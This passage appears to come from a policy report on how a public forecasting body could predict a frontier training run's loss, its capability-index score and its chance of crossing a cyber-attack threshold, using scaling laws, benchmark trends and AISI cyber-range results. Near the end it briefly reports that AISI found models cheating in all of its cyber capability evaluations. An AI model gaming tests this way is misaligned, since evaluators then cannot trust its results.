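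Choosing the wrong formula can distort a forecast more than noisy data. The best-known early scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had no floor. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that leave out the floor find that loss is proportional to roughly C^−0.05. With its original constants, the 2020 law predicts a loss of about 1.25 for the example run, far below any estimate in this section that includes a floor. Kaplan's team measured loss on different text, but much of the difference comes from the missing floor.

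The standard formula may have the wrong shape too. It adds the penalties for size and data as if they were independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta and found that increasing both together lowers the loss more than the formula allows. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k, which adds one more constant to fit:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

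They then fitted both formulas to a grid of their own small runs and predicted three runs about ten times larger than any in the grid. The standard formula was off by 5.2 percent on average and the new one by 0.7 percent. On another team's data, the errors were 2.5 percent for the standard formula and 2.3 percent for the new one, so the new formula isn't always much better. A forecaster should fit both and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning.

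At a loss of 1.80, an error of 0.7 percent is 0.013 and one of 2.3 percent is 0.041. If the forecaster allows 1.5 percent for error in the shape of the curve and adds the random error in the small runs, the standard error is about 0.03. The forecast for the example run is therefore a loss of 1.80, with a 90 percent chance of a result between 1.75 and 1.85. This range may be too narrow, because Videau and colleagues extrapolated only by a factor of ten, while the example run requires a factor of 300.

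### Two fits to the same experiments

An outsider who can't see the small-run results has to use published constants. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has two well-known sets, both based on the 2022 experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues published one, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication attempt by the research group Epoch AI, provides the other. (Chinchilla is the model that the 2022 team built to test its findings.) The table applies both sets to the example run, with N = 10^12 and D = 5 × 10^13.

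| Part of the formula | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 406.4 ÷ N^0.3392 = 0.035 | 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 = 0.032 |
| Data penalty | 410.7 ÷ D^0.2849 = 0.051 | 2,085.43 ÷ D^0.3658 = 0.020 |
| Predicted loss | 1.78 | 1.87 |

The predictions differ by 0.09, which is more than the 0.053 of reducible loss that the example run has left under Epoch's constants. If those constants are right, no model of any size, trained on any amount of data, could reach the 1.78 that the original constants predict.

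Both sets of constants give a loss of 2.53 for a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, which is well within the range of the experiments. They diverge at the larger scales a forecaster needs, so smaller models would not have revealed the problem.

The difference comes from rounding and a fitting mistake in the 2022 paper. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered about 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot. The original constants fitted these points badly. The 2022 paper gave the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The 2022 team had also averaged the errors over its runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the software stopped before it had found the best fit. Members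 of the team later confirmed this.

The same mistake made the original results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the 2022 paper's guidance on how to divide compute between parameters and data. But developers use the formula mainly to choose a model's size, and constants that are good enough for that can still predict the loss poorly.

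Epoch's constants are the better choice, and there is no reason to average 1.78 and 1.87, because the 2022 team has acknowledged the error. But Epoch's floor has a standard error of 0.03, and most of that uncertainty carries over to the predicted loss at this size. By the same constants, ten times as much compute would lower the example run's loss by only 0.018, so an outsider could barely tell the two runs apart.

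Public constants are more useful for predicting how much loss will improve between models than for predicting its level. Suppose the developer's last model used a tenth of the compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters. With the original constants, the predicted improvement in the example run is 0.037, and with Epoch's it is 0.027. These predictions differ by only 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the level, because the floor cancels out when one loss is subtracted from the other. If a developer will disclose only one loss figure, the body should ask for the loss of its latest finished model, along with that model's size and data. Predicting from that model works only if the developer has kept roughly the same methods.

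Some details of the plan barely affect the predicted loss at this scale. A fifth of the example run's tokens are repeats, which the formula counts as new. Excluding them would raise the predicted loss by less than 0.004 with either set of constants.

### Where to get the constants

The forecasting body can use public constants, ask for the developer's small-run results, or train its own small models. The table compares these options for the example run, assuming $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilization as before. The error figures are rough judgments based on the evidence above.

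| Source of the constants | Computing cost | Likely error in the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Published fits | None | 0.1 or more |
| The developer's small-run results | About $2.6 million, which the developer would spend anyway | About 0.03 |
| The body's own runs, up to 10^23 FLOP, with public methods | About $260,000 | 0.05 or more |

Published fits differ on the floor, and they also predict loss on the text that researchers used in 2022, with the tokenizer of that time. A quarter of the example run's data is code, which is usually easier to predict than prose. The developer will measure loss on its own held-out text, so even a perfect prediction from the 2022 formula would not be for the loss the developer measures.

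The developer's results are by far the best source, because they reflect the methods, data and tokenizer of the actual run. Their weakness is that the developer chose which runs to do and reports the losses itself. To test the results cheaply, the body can fit the formula to the nine smaller runs, predict the tenth and compare the prediction with the reported loss. It can also pick one of the runs and have the developer repeat it with an official present. A run of 10^22 FLOP would take 1,000 chips about seven hours and cost around $14,000. A developer that had made up its losses couldn't easily pass, and the official wouldn't need to see the code.

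The body's own runs would be affordable. All the runs that Videau and colleagues used to fit their grid took about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost around $4,300 at the same prices. They cut this compute by almost 80 percent with an L-shaped design, in which they trained the smallest models on varying amounts of data and models of varying size on the smallest amounts of data. With this design, their own formula was off by 1.2 percent on the largest runs, while the standard formula was off by 14.6 percent. A body with a small budget would be tempted to use the L-shaped design, but would get a very bad forecast if it used the standard formula.

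Runs can also be too small to support a useful forecast. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million, with a typical error of about 8 percent. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and it may be one for deciding how much additional data would help. But at a loss of 1.80, an 8 percent error is 0.14, more than all the reducible loss the example run has left.

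The larger problem is that officials don't know the developer's methods. They can train a careful series of small runs with published methods, but the results may not apply to the developer's. If the developer handed over its code and a sample of its data, the body's runs would be as informative as the developer's and fully independent. But the developer would be revealing its most valuable secrets, and officials could learn nearly as much by observing a few runs on its premises. The body's own runs are probably most useful for training its staff, who will find it hard to judge another team's small-run series if they have never fitted one.

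### When methods improve

A scaling law describes one set of training methods, and developers keep changing theirs. Forecasters usually account for this by treating better methods as extra compute. If new methods reach a given loss with a sixth of the compute, a forecaster can keep the old constants and multiply C by six.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that a year of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about a sixfold increase in training compute. In the example developer's formula, multiplying compute by six reduces the reducible loss from 0.100 to 0.075. A series of small runs that was a year out of date would therefore make the prediction about 0.025 too high, which is nearly as large as the standard error. A series three months out of date would make it only about 0.007 too high. If AI had doubled the speed of research, as the developer estimates in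 its plan, these errors would be about 0.044 and 0.013. The sixfold estimate is based on benchmark scores, so part of the gain may come from post-training and have no effect on pretraining loss.

Public constants are much further out of date. If methods had improved sixfold every year from 2022 to 2027, the methods behind the published fits would need nearly 8,000 times as much compute to match the developer's. Nobody knows whether the rate was that steady, but even a much lower one would make a big difference over five years.

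Compute figures alone would have misled officials in 2026. Kaplan, writing for Anthropic on December 4, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Someone who relied on those estimates and on old constants would have overestimated the models' compute and underestimated Anthropic's methods. The first error lowers the predicted loss and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

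A company can measure its own efficiency gains quite directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies use last year's scaling law to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to match this year's model, then divide by the compute they actually used. In Davidson's invented example, the new model used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 10^26, so the gain is about threefold. A forecasting body could do the same calculation if the developer kept the small-run series for its previous model, so the disclosure schedule should ask for that series as well as the new model's.

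Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson illustrates this, again with made-up numbers, by supposing that mixtures of experts give a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. Advice from the 2022 experiments on balancing parameters and data is a real example. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), switching to it from the 2020 advice had the same effect as using 1.75 times as much compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times as much for one the size of Google's PaLM.

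Forecasting from a series of small runs is difficult because a method that will matter a great deal in the full run may hardly seem worth using in the small ones. The method should make the fitted curve slightly steeper, but steepness is hard to measure over a limited range. The forecast loss is also likely to be too high, since developers keep the methods that work at large scale and drop the others. A forecaster who sees an important new method in the plan should allow for a somewhat lower loss than the curve predicts.

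### New architectures

The shape of the curve carries over to new designs better than its constants do. *Universal scaling law* (November 2026) lists studies that found scaling laws for different architectures, data mixes and optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training). But a developer that changes its architecture must refit the constants. For a mixture of experts, the forecaster also needs a formula that accounts for the number of experts, since N could mean all the parameters or only the active ones.

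*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a method that replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on many past training runs. The network predicts the result of pretraining from the full list of training settings, instead of just model size and the amount of data. This method would suit a forecasting body that had collected plans and results from several developers, because the network could learn from all of them at once.

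Some evidence suggests that such methods can work on designs they weren't trained on. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the learned method beat the conventional formulas on two unfamiliar groups of models, one of which mixed a standard design with a different one. However, the largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the example run's. The method predicts accuracy on tasks, and a forecaster using it before a run still needs a separate formula to predict loss from compute. For a frontier run with a new architecture, no public method can yet replace small runs of that architecture.

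### OpenAI's published losses

OpenAI's figures show how quickly a trend can fail. A forecaster who had seen only Pachocki's published losses for the period up to February 2026, and who extended the older of the two lines that Cotra and Denain fitted, would have predicted a fall in loss of 0.017 over the nine months to November, based on a rate of 0.022 a year. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, the fall was 0.117.

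The forecast would have been 0.10 too high, more than three times the standard error assumed for the example run. OpenAI's models had improved as much in nine months as they would have in over five years on the old trend.

The break may be less sharp than it looks when drawn as two straight lines. The newer line covers less than a year, and Cotra and Denain located the break after seeing the data. Don't Worry About the Vase pointed out that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came in 2024, so it could distort the older part of the curve but can't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss.

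Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their progress. Ivanov has evidence against this from 19 open-weight models, whose losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together. OpenAI's models could be different, but extra code in the training data is unlikely to explain all of a drop this large.

Knowing what caused the break would be more useful to a forecaster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

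gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a plausible explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. Then it fixed the problem and used everything at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

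If gw is right, a forecaster with the training plan for Spud could have predicted the break. The plan would have shown the jump in compute, and the small-run series would have shown two years of better methods. Another possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up OpenAI's research. A recent small-run series would have reflected that too, because it measures how good the methods are regardless of why they improved. The series does have to be recent, since loss falls by about 0.04 in three months at OpenAI's new rate. The body should therefore ask for at least a few new small runs just before the start date.

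The body can also correct its forecast while the run is under way, but it can't just put the number of tokens so far into the formula. As Hoffmann and colleagues explained, a model partway through a long run has a higher loss than one that has finished a shorter run on the same number of tokens, because developers reduce the size of the training steps toward the end of a run. *Universal scaling law* describes a separate scaling law for each fraction of a run, so the body can use the losses of small models at their halfway points to predict the loss of a large model at its halfway point, provided that all of them have the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

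To predict the loss halfway through a run, the forecasting body would need the developer to report the losses of its small runs at several points during training, which the developer almost certainly records anyway. The example run reaches its halfway point on April 15, 2027. If its loss is then well below the prediction, the forecasting body can warn testers and network defenders more than six weeks before pretraining ends.

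## Predicting what the finished model will be able to do

To tell officials whether the example model could break into a company network, the forecasting body has to convert the model's predicted loss of 1.80 into a general measure of ability, use that to estimate the particular skill, and compare the estimate with the capability threshold. Each step adds error. The conversion from loss to general ability usually adds the most, because post-training happens in between.

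The general measure is a capability index, a single score that combines results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (M − D)))

M is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If s is 0.2, a model five points above the difficulty scores 73 percent. Fitting these values to all the known scores together makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

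Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and warns that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are. The size of a point depends on the assumed curve, so a ten-point gain near the bottom of the scale may not be the same improvement as one near the top.

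### From loss to the index

In December 2026, Kaplan compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the index. The table's figures come from *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, and its release dates come from Epoch.

| Models | Months apart | Change in loss | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | Almost none | 130 to 140 |
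| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | None (both about 0.904) | 127 to 142.5 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 11 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 127 to 149 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 9 | 0.904 to 0.876 | 127 to 137 |

Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which came between the other two Sonnets and had nearly the same loss, scored 133. OpenAI's first big reasoning models were o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. A forecaster who knew o3's exact loss and assumed it would perform about as well as other models with that loss would have underestimated its score by 22 points.

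The scores don't appear to be peculiar to Anthropic's version of the index, since it agrees with the public version to within two points for these models. According to a set of unofficial notes titled *Epoch AI*, however, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Loss still matters. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. Some of that gain probably came from nine months of better post-training, so the figures aren't a reliable basis for estimating how many points each 0.01 reduction in loss adds.

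The pattern also holds over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase observed that OpenAI's published losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Those two models score 126 and 153 on Epoch AI's public index, so OpenAI's models gained about ten points a year with almost no help from pretraining.

Ivanov estimated the same quantity for open-weight models, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted the index score as a linear function of the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52 percent as fast as the best models'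 scores, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

Loss and date together explain 90 percent of the variation in the scores, which is a good fit. But Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for the available machine, and restricting the sample to a single developer can change the result more. Ivanov also doubts that the figure would apply to closed models, particularly if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training. Closed models may gain more from post-training than open ones do, judging by the ten points a year at OpenAI, although that period includes the one-time switch to reasoning models.

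A low loss limit wouldn't necessarily rule out very strong models. Larsen and colleagues think it's plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they're right, a forecaster can't use predicted loss as an upper bound on ability.

### What a given loss has meant so far

Pachocki tried to link specific losses to achievements. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects the next transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but what they will be is unknown.

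That is a loose forecast with a rough timetable. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that window in about five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, or in about three years at the rate before February 2026. But Larsen and colleagues list "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged.

The window is also specific to OpenAI's private code, so nobody could say whether the example run's predicted loss of 1.80 lies above or below 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. The forecasting body could fix this by having every developer measure loss on one shared text, corrected for differences between tokenizers. It would then learn which abilities had appeared at which loss across the industry. But that record would only describe past models, and one model's strength in mathematics at a loss of 0.76 is no evidence of what another will do in biology at 0.69.

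### Forecasting from past models' scores

A forecaster can extrapolate from the benchmark results of earlier models without first predicting the loss. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of doing this, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two use an S-shaped curve to predict a benchmark score directly. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, and then use an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure.

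They tried two general measures. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people pick the better of two models' answers. The other was PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results across a set of benchmarks. Earlier research had found that PC-1 captures about 80 percent of the variation between models.

Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods by testing them on models that had already been released. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. They scored the predictions only for models that were the best of their time. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

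| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave more accurate predictions than compute in both two-step methods, presumably because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. But it gives the same prediction for every model due in July 2027, whether the developer uses 10^25 FLOP or 10^27, so a forecasting body that relied on dates alone would make no use of the training plan. The comparison also somewhat understates how useful compute is, since the 38 models came from many developers with very different methods. Compute should be a much better guide within one developer's series of models. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that these error figures are noisy because few models were ever the best of their time.

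They then predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026, using release date and Elo because developers had stopped disclosing compute. They made a low forecast, for a simple agent with basic tools, and a high one, based on the best published agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the forecasts were 54 and 87 percent. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they were 55 and 66 percent.

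The results were mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, about the best score any major developer had published by then, so the high forecast was roughly six points too high. The low forecast was twenty points below the roughly 74 percent that the same model scored on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, although the limits on the agent were different. On Cybench, Anthropic had reported 76.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 by September, with ten attempts at each challenge. That was ten points above the high forecast, four months before the forecast date.

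The large miss happened because Pimpale and colleagues expected their simple agent to stay as far behind the best one as it was when they wrote. At that time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the software bugs with the simple agent and 62 percent with the best one. The gap then shrank to about seven points as models got better at working without elaborate help. They predicted the best score quite well but misjudged how much effort people would need to reach it. That is a serious mistake in a forecast of misuse, because it underestimates what an attacker with ordinary tools could do.

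Pimpale and colleagues describe two other approaches, Observational Scaling Laws and Sloth, which work for a new family of models only after someone has tested a member of that family on several benchmarks. Neither can be used for a wholly new design, but they may still be usable for the example run. If the developer gave its ten small models the planned post-training, the body could test those, although models that small would probably fail nearly every network break-in.

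### When the trend breaks

Extrapolating the index itself works well until the rate of progress changes. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 a year later. Each was the best model listed at the time. A straight line through those two points predicts a top score of 161.3 for early June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The line predicts 165 for late September, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model's score as 166. But Epoch recalculates old scores as new results come in, so a forecaster working in December 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.

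A forecaster in the middle of 2024 would have done much worse. Models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, and extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 gives 139 for December 2025, 16 points below the actual result. The frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that growth had sped up by 90 percent, so the date is uncertain even with hindsight.

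Official forecasters could do better than this because a change in the trend may show up first in one company's plans. In a late-2026 comment on LessWrong, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that only OpenAI's models had accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggested that the second change might simply be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

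If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, training plans would have given a forecasting body some warning of Anthropic's recent acceleration. An official reading Anthropic's plans in 2025 would have seen a big increase in reinforcement learning compute, and would already have known what a similar increase did at OpenAI. No outsider could have made that comparison. But the data are sparse, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. If that is the main cause, the training plan gives less warning.

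### From the index to a particular skill

Even if the body knew the finished model's exact index score, it could still be wrong about a particular skill, because models with the same general score are good at different things. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164 and scored 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. A forecaster who used the overall index to predict which model was the better programmer would have picked the wrong one.

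Pimpale and colleagues also measured this error. When they predicted a benchmark from PC-1, calculated from the other benchmarks, the typical error was 6.8 percentage points. That is fairly good, but it probably makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the six benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, which tend to rise together. Skill at breaking into networks is less like the average benchmark, and a developer can improve it a lot by including more of it in the reinforcement learning plan.

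Some skills need a different curve. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* predicts METR's time horizon, the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, by fitting a straight line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon. Because the horizon is on a logarithmic scale, small errors in the index become large errors in hours. If the horizon doubles with every four points, an index forecast eight points too low will understate the horizon by a factor of four.

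The same analysis describes two practical problems. First, METR's collection has very few tasks longer than 16 hours, so METR may be unable to measure the horizon for tasks that the most capable models complete half the time. If a forecaster predicted 40 hours, nobody could confirm it. The horizon for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time is shorter and still within range, so for now it is a better forecasting target. Second, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same name, and Anthropic at first set the wrong one to 130 on its internal index. The two versions are three points apart by Kaplan's figures. An error of that size is easy to make and can matter to a borderline decision, so a body that uses a developer's index should check the scale before it uses any scores.

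### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a hard test for this kind of forecasting with results from a cyber range, a simulated network where people or models can practice attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

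Lee gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 on the Epoch index and GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Epoch lists Sol at 161, with a 90 percent interval from 158.7 to 164.4. So the difference between a model that never succeeded and one that always did was about four points, not much more than the uncertainty in measuring a single model.

A model's success rate on a multi-step attack can rise this quickly from near zero because every step has to work. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has to get each one right the first time. If it succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it completes 36 percent of attacks, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real models can retry a failed step. But someone who tracked only the final result would see almost no successes at first and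 then mostly successes.

A score of zero also gives very little information about a model's true success rate. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, that rate could still be as high as 26 percent without the result being very surprising. A testing team should therefore record how far each attempt got. A model that reliably completes 15 of 20 steps is much closer to succeeding than one that gets stuck at step three, although both score zero.

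A forecaster could have used the index trend to predict GPT-6 Astra's general strength to within about a point. There were also many signs that cyber ability was rising quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, and within weeks GPT-5.5 completed one of the institute's multi-step simulations. The length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling faster than before, and AISI and the security company Irregular had found that models succeeded more often when testers let them use more tokens.

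None of this showed how hard Zero Energy was. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak route built in for models to find. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Astra models solved it the first time the institute tested them, so there were no earlier scores to extrapolate from. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range's builders presumably knew more about its difficulty than any outside forecaster did.

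I would not expect much more from a forecaster than a modest probability here.

If a forecaster had said in July 2026 that there was a 25 percent chance a model would defeat a hardened network by the end of the year, the forecast would have been useful even though the forecaster considered success unlikely. The estimate is above the 20 percent cutoff assumed earlier for legal duties, and far above the cutoff for warning network defenders. Some colleagues would still have thought it alarmist.

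### From the skill to the threshold

The Zero Energy results also show that the wording of a threshold can greatly affect whether a model crosses it. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been failures, but more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have counted. Whether GPT-6 Astra crossed a threshold of "succeeds in at least half of runs" would therefore have depended only on the time limit.

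AISI has found that raising the limit on compute changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. The sample forecast for the example run therefore fixes the tools, the number of attempts and the budget in advance. A body that raises its limits every year will measure faster progress than one that doesn't, so it should keep at least one set of tests at the old limits.

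The threshold is also only a stand-in for the danger officials care about. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to measure what the model can do, since anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap, because a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and the test can't show how often that would happen.

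Tests can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly configured test has shown some skill, but not the skill the threshold describes. Testers have to read the records of successful runs before counting those runs, including the runs of older models that forecasters use to fit their curves.

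### The example run's chance of crossing

The forecasting body can now finish its forecast for the example run. The scores here come from its own index, so they can't be compared with scores on Epoch's index, where 160 would correspond to a model from spring 2026.

Suppose the developer's previous model scored 144 and finished pretraining at a loss of 1.89, using a tenth of the new run's compute and year-old methods. The predicted loss for the new run is 1.80, or 0.09 lower. If each 0.01 drop in loss has added about one point in the past, better pretraining adds 9 points. A year of improvements in post-training adds another 7, close to Ivanov's estimate for open models. The forecast is 144 + 9 + 7 = 160.

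The next table gives a plausible standard deviation for each error in that sum.

| Source of error | Points |
|---|---|
| Predicted loss, off by 0.03 | 3 |
| Number of points per 0.01 of loss | 2 |
| Gain from post-training | 7 |
| Measurement of the finished model's score | 2 |
| All four combined | 8 |

If the errors are independent, the body combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 8 points. Most of this combined error comes from post-training. Even if the body knew the final loss exactly, the combined error would fall only to 7.5 points. Predicting pretraining loss to within 0.03 is therefore worthwhile, but predicting it more precisely would hardly help.

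The threshold is completing at least half of the named network break-ins. The body uses the S-shaped curve and the results of older models to find the index score that corresponds to this threshold. Suppose the set contains 100 break-ins. The developer's previous model, with an index score of 144, completed 5 of them, and another company's model, with a score of 150, completed 10. The curve through those two results reaches 50 break-ins at a score of 168.

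With a forecast of 160 and a standard deviation of 8, the result would have to land at least one standard deviation above the forecast to reach the threshold of 168. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 16 percent, just below the 20 percent cutoff for legal duties.

If the forecasters expect post-training to add 13 points instead of 7, the forecast rises to 166, only a quarter of a standard deviation below the threshold, and the chance of crossing it becomes 40 percent. An estimate of 13 would not be extreme, since it is about halfway between the 10 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 15.5 that separate GPT-4o from o1. Two competent forecasters who disagree only about the gain from post-training could therefore disagree about whether the duties should apply.

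The position of the threshold is uncertain too. If the model at 150 had completed 12 break-ins instead of 10, the curve would have reached 50 at a score of 163. With 8 break-ins, it would have done so at 179. Allowing a standard deviation of 6 points for this uncertainty raises the total error to 10 points. That alone raises the chance of crossing from 40 to 42 percent with the higher forecast, and from 16 to 21 percent with the lower one, which puts the lower forecast above the cutoff.

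A body that can't choose between the two post-training assumptions could average them, which gives about 32 percent, close to the 30 percent in the sample forecast. It should still treat that figure as somewhat too precise, because normal distributions make large surprises rare, but the arrival of reasoning models was a surprise of sixteen points in a year and a half.

The body could reduce the largest error, the one from post-training, before the run starts. Developers often try new post-training methods on a model they already have. If the developer of the example run applied its planned reinforcement learning to its previous pretrained model, testers could measure the gain directly on the index and on the break-ins. Suppose this cut the post-training error from 7 points to 3.5 and left the forecast at 160. The chance of crossing the threshold would fall from 21 to 16 percent, and the developer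 would avoid the duties. If the test instead showed a gain of 13 points, officials would have good evidence for imposing the duties, three months before the new model's pretraining began.

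## Staffing the forecasting body and scoring its record

A team of about twenty could forecast every large training run in a year if some of its members have trained large models themselves. Such people are scarce and expensive, and most of them work for the companies whose runs the body would forecast. The team's forecasting skill would also be hard to measure, because a handful of runs a year provides very little evidence.

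### The people the work requires

The forecast starts from the results of the developer's series of small training runs. A statistician can fit a curve to these results, but someone who has run large pretraining is more likely to notice that one run stopped early, or that the developer changed its settings halfway through the series. The body needs perhaps three people with this experience, because one of them will often be barred from working on a former employer's forecast.

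Reinforcement learning researchers are even more useful, because post-training causes most of the error in the example run's forecast. If they could cut that error from 7 index points to 5, the combined error would fall from 8 points to 6.5. Four would be a sensible number.

Evaluators connect the index to particular dangers, and a specialist in one danger can't easily cover another. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, results vary greatly even between areas of cyber, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. The body might hire two specialists in network attacks and one each in biology, chemistry and AI research. Between forecasts they would retest older models, whose scores determine where each threshold falls. The institute's quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and its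 most thorough tests take several weeks.

Two statisticians would combine the errors and keep the record, and two lawyers would negotiate confidentiality terms and defend forecasts on appeal. A director, a security officer and two software engineers would bring the total to twenty.

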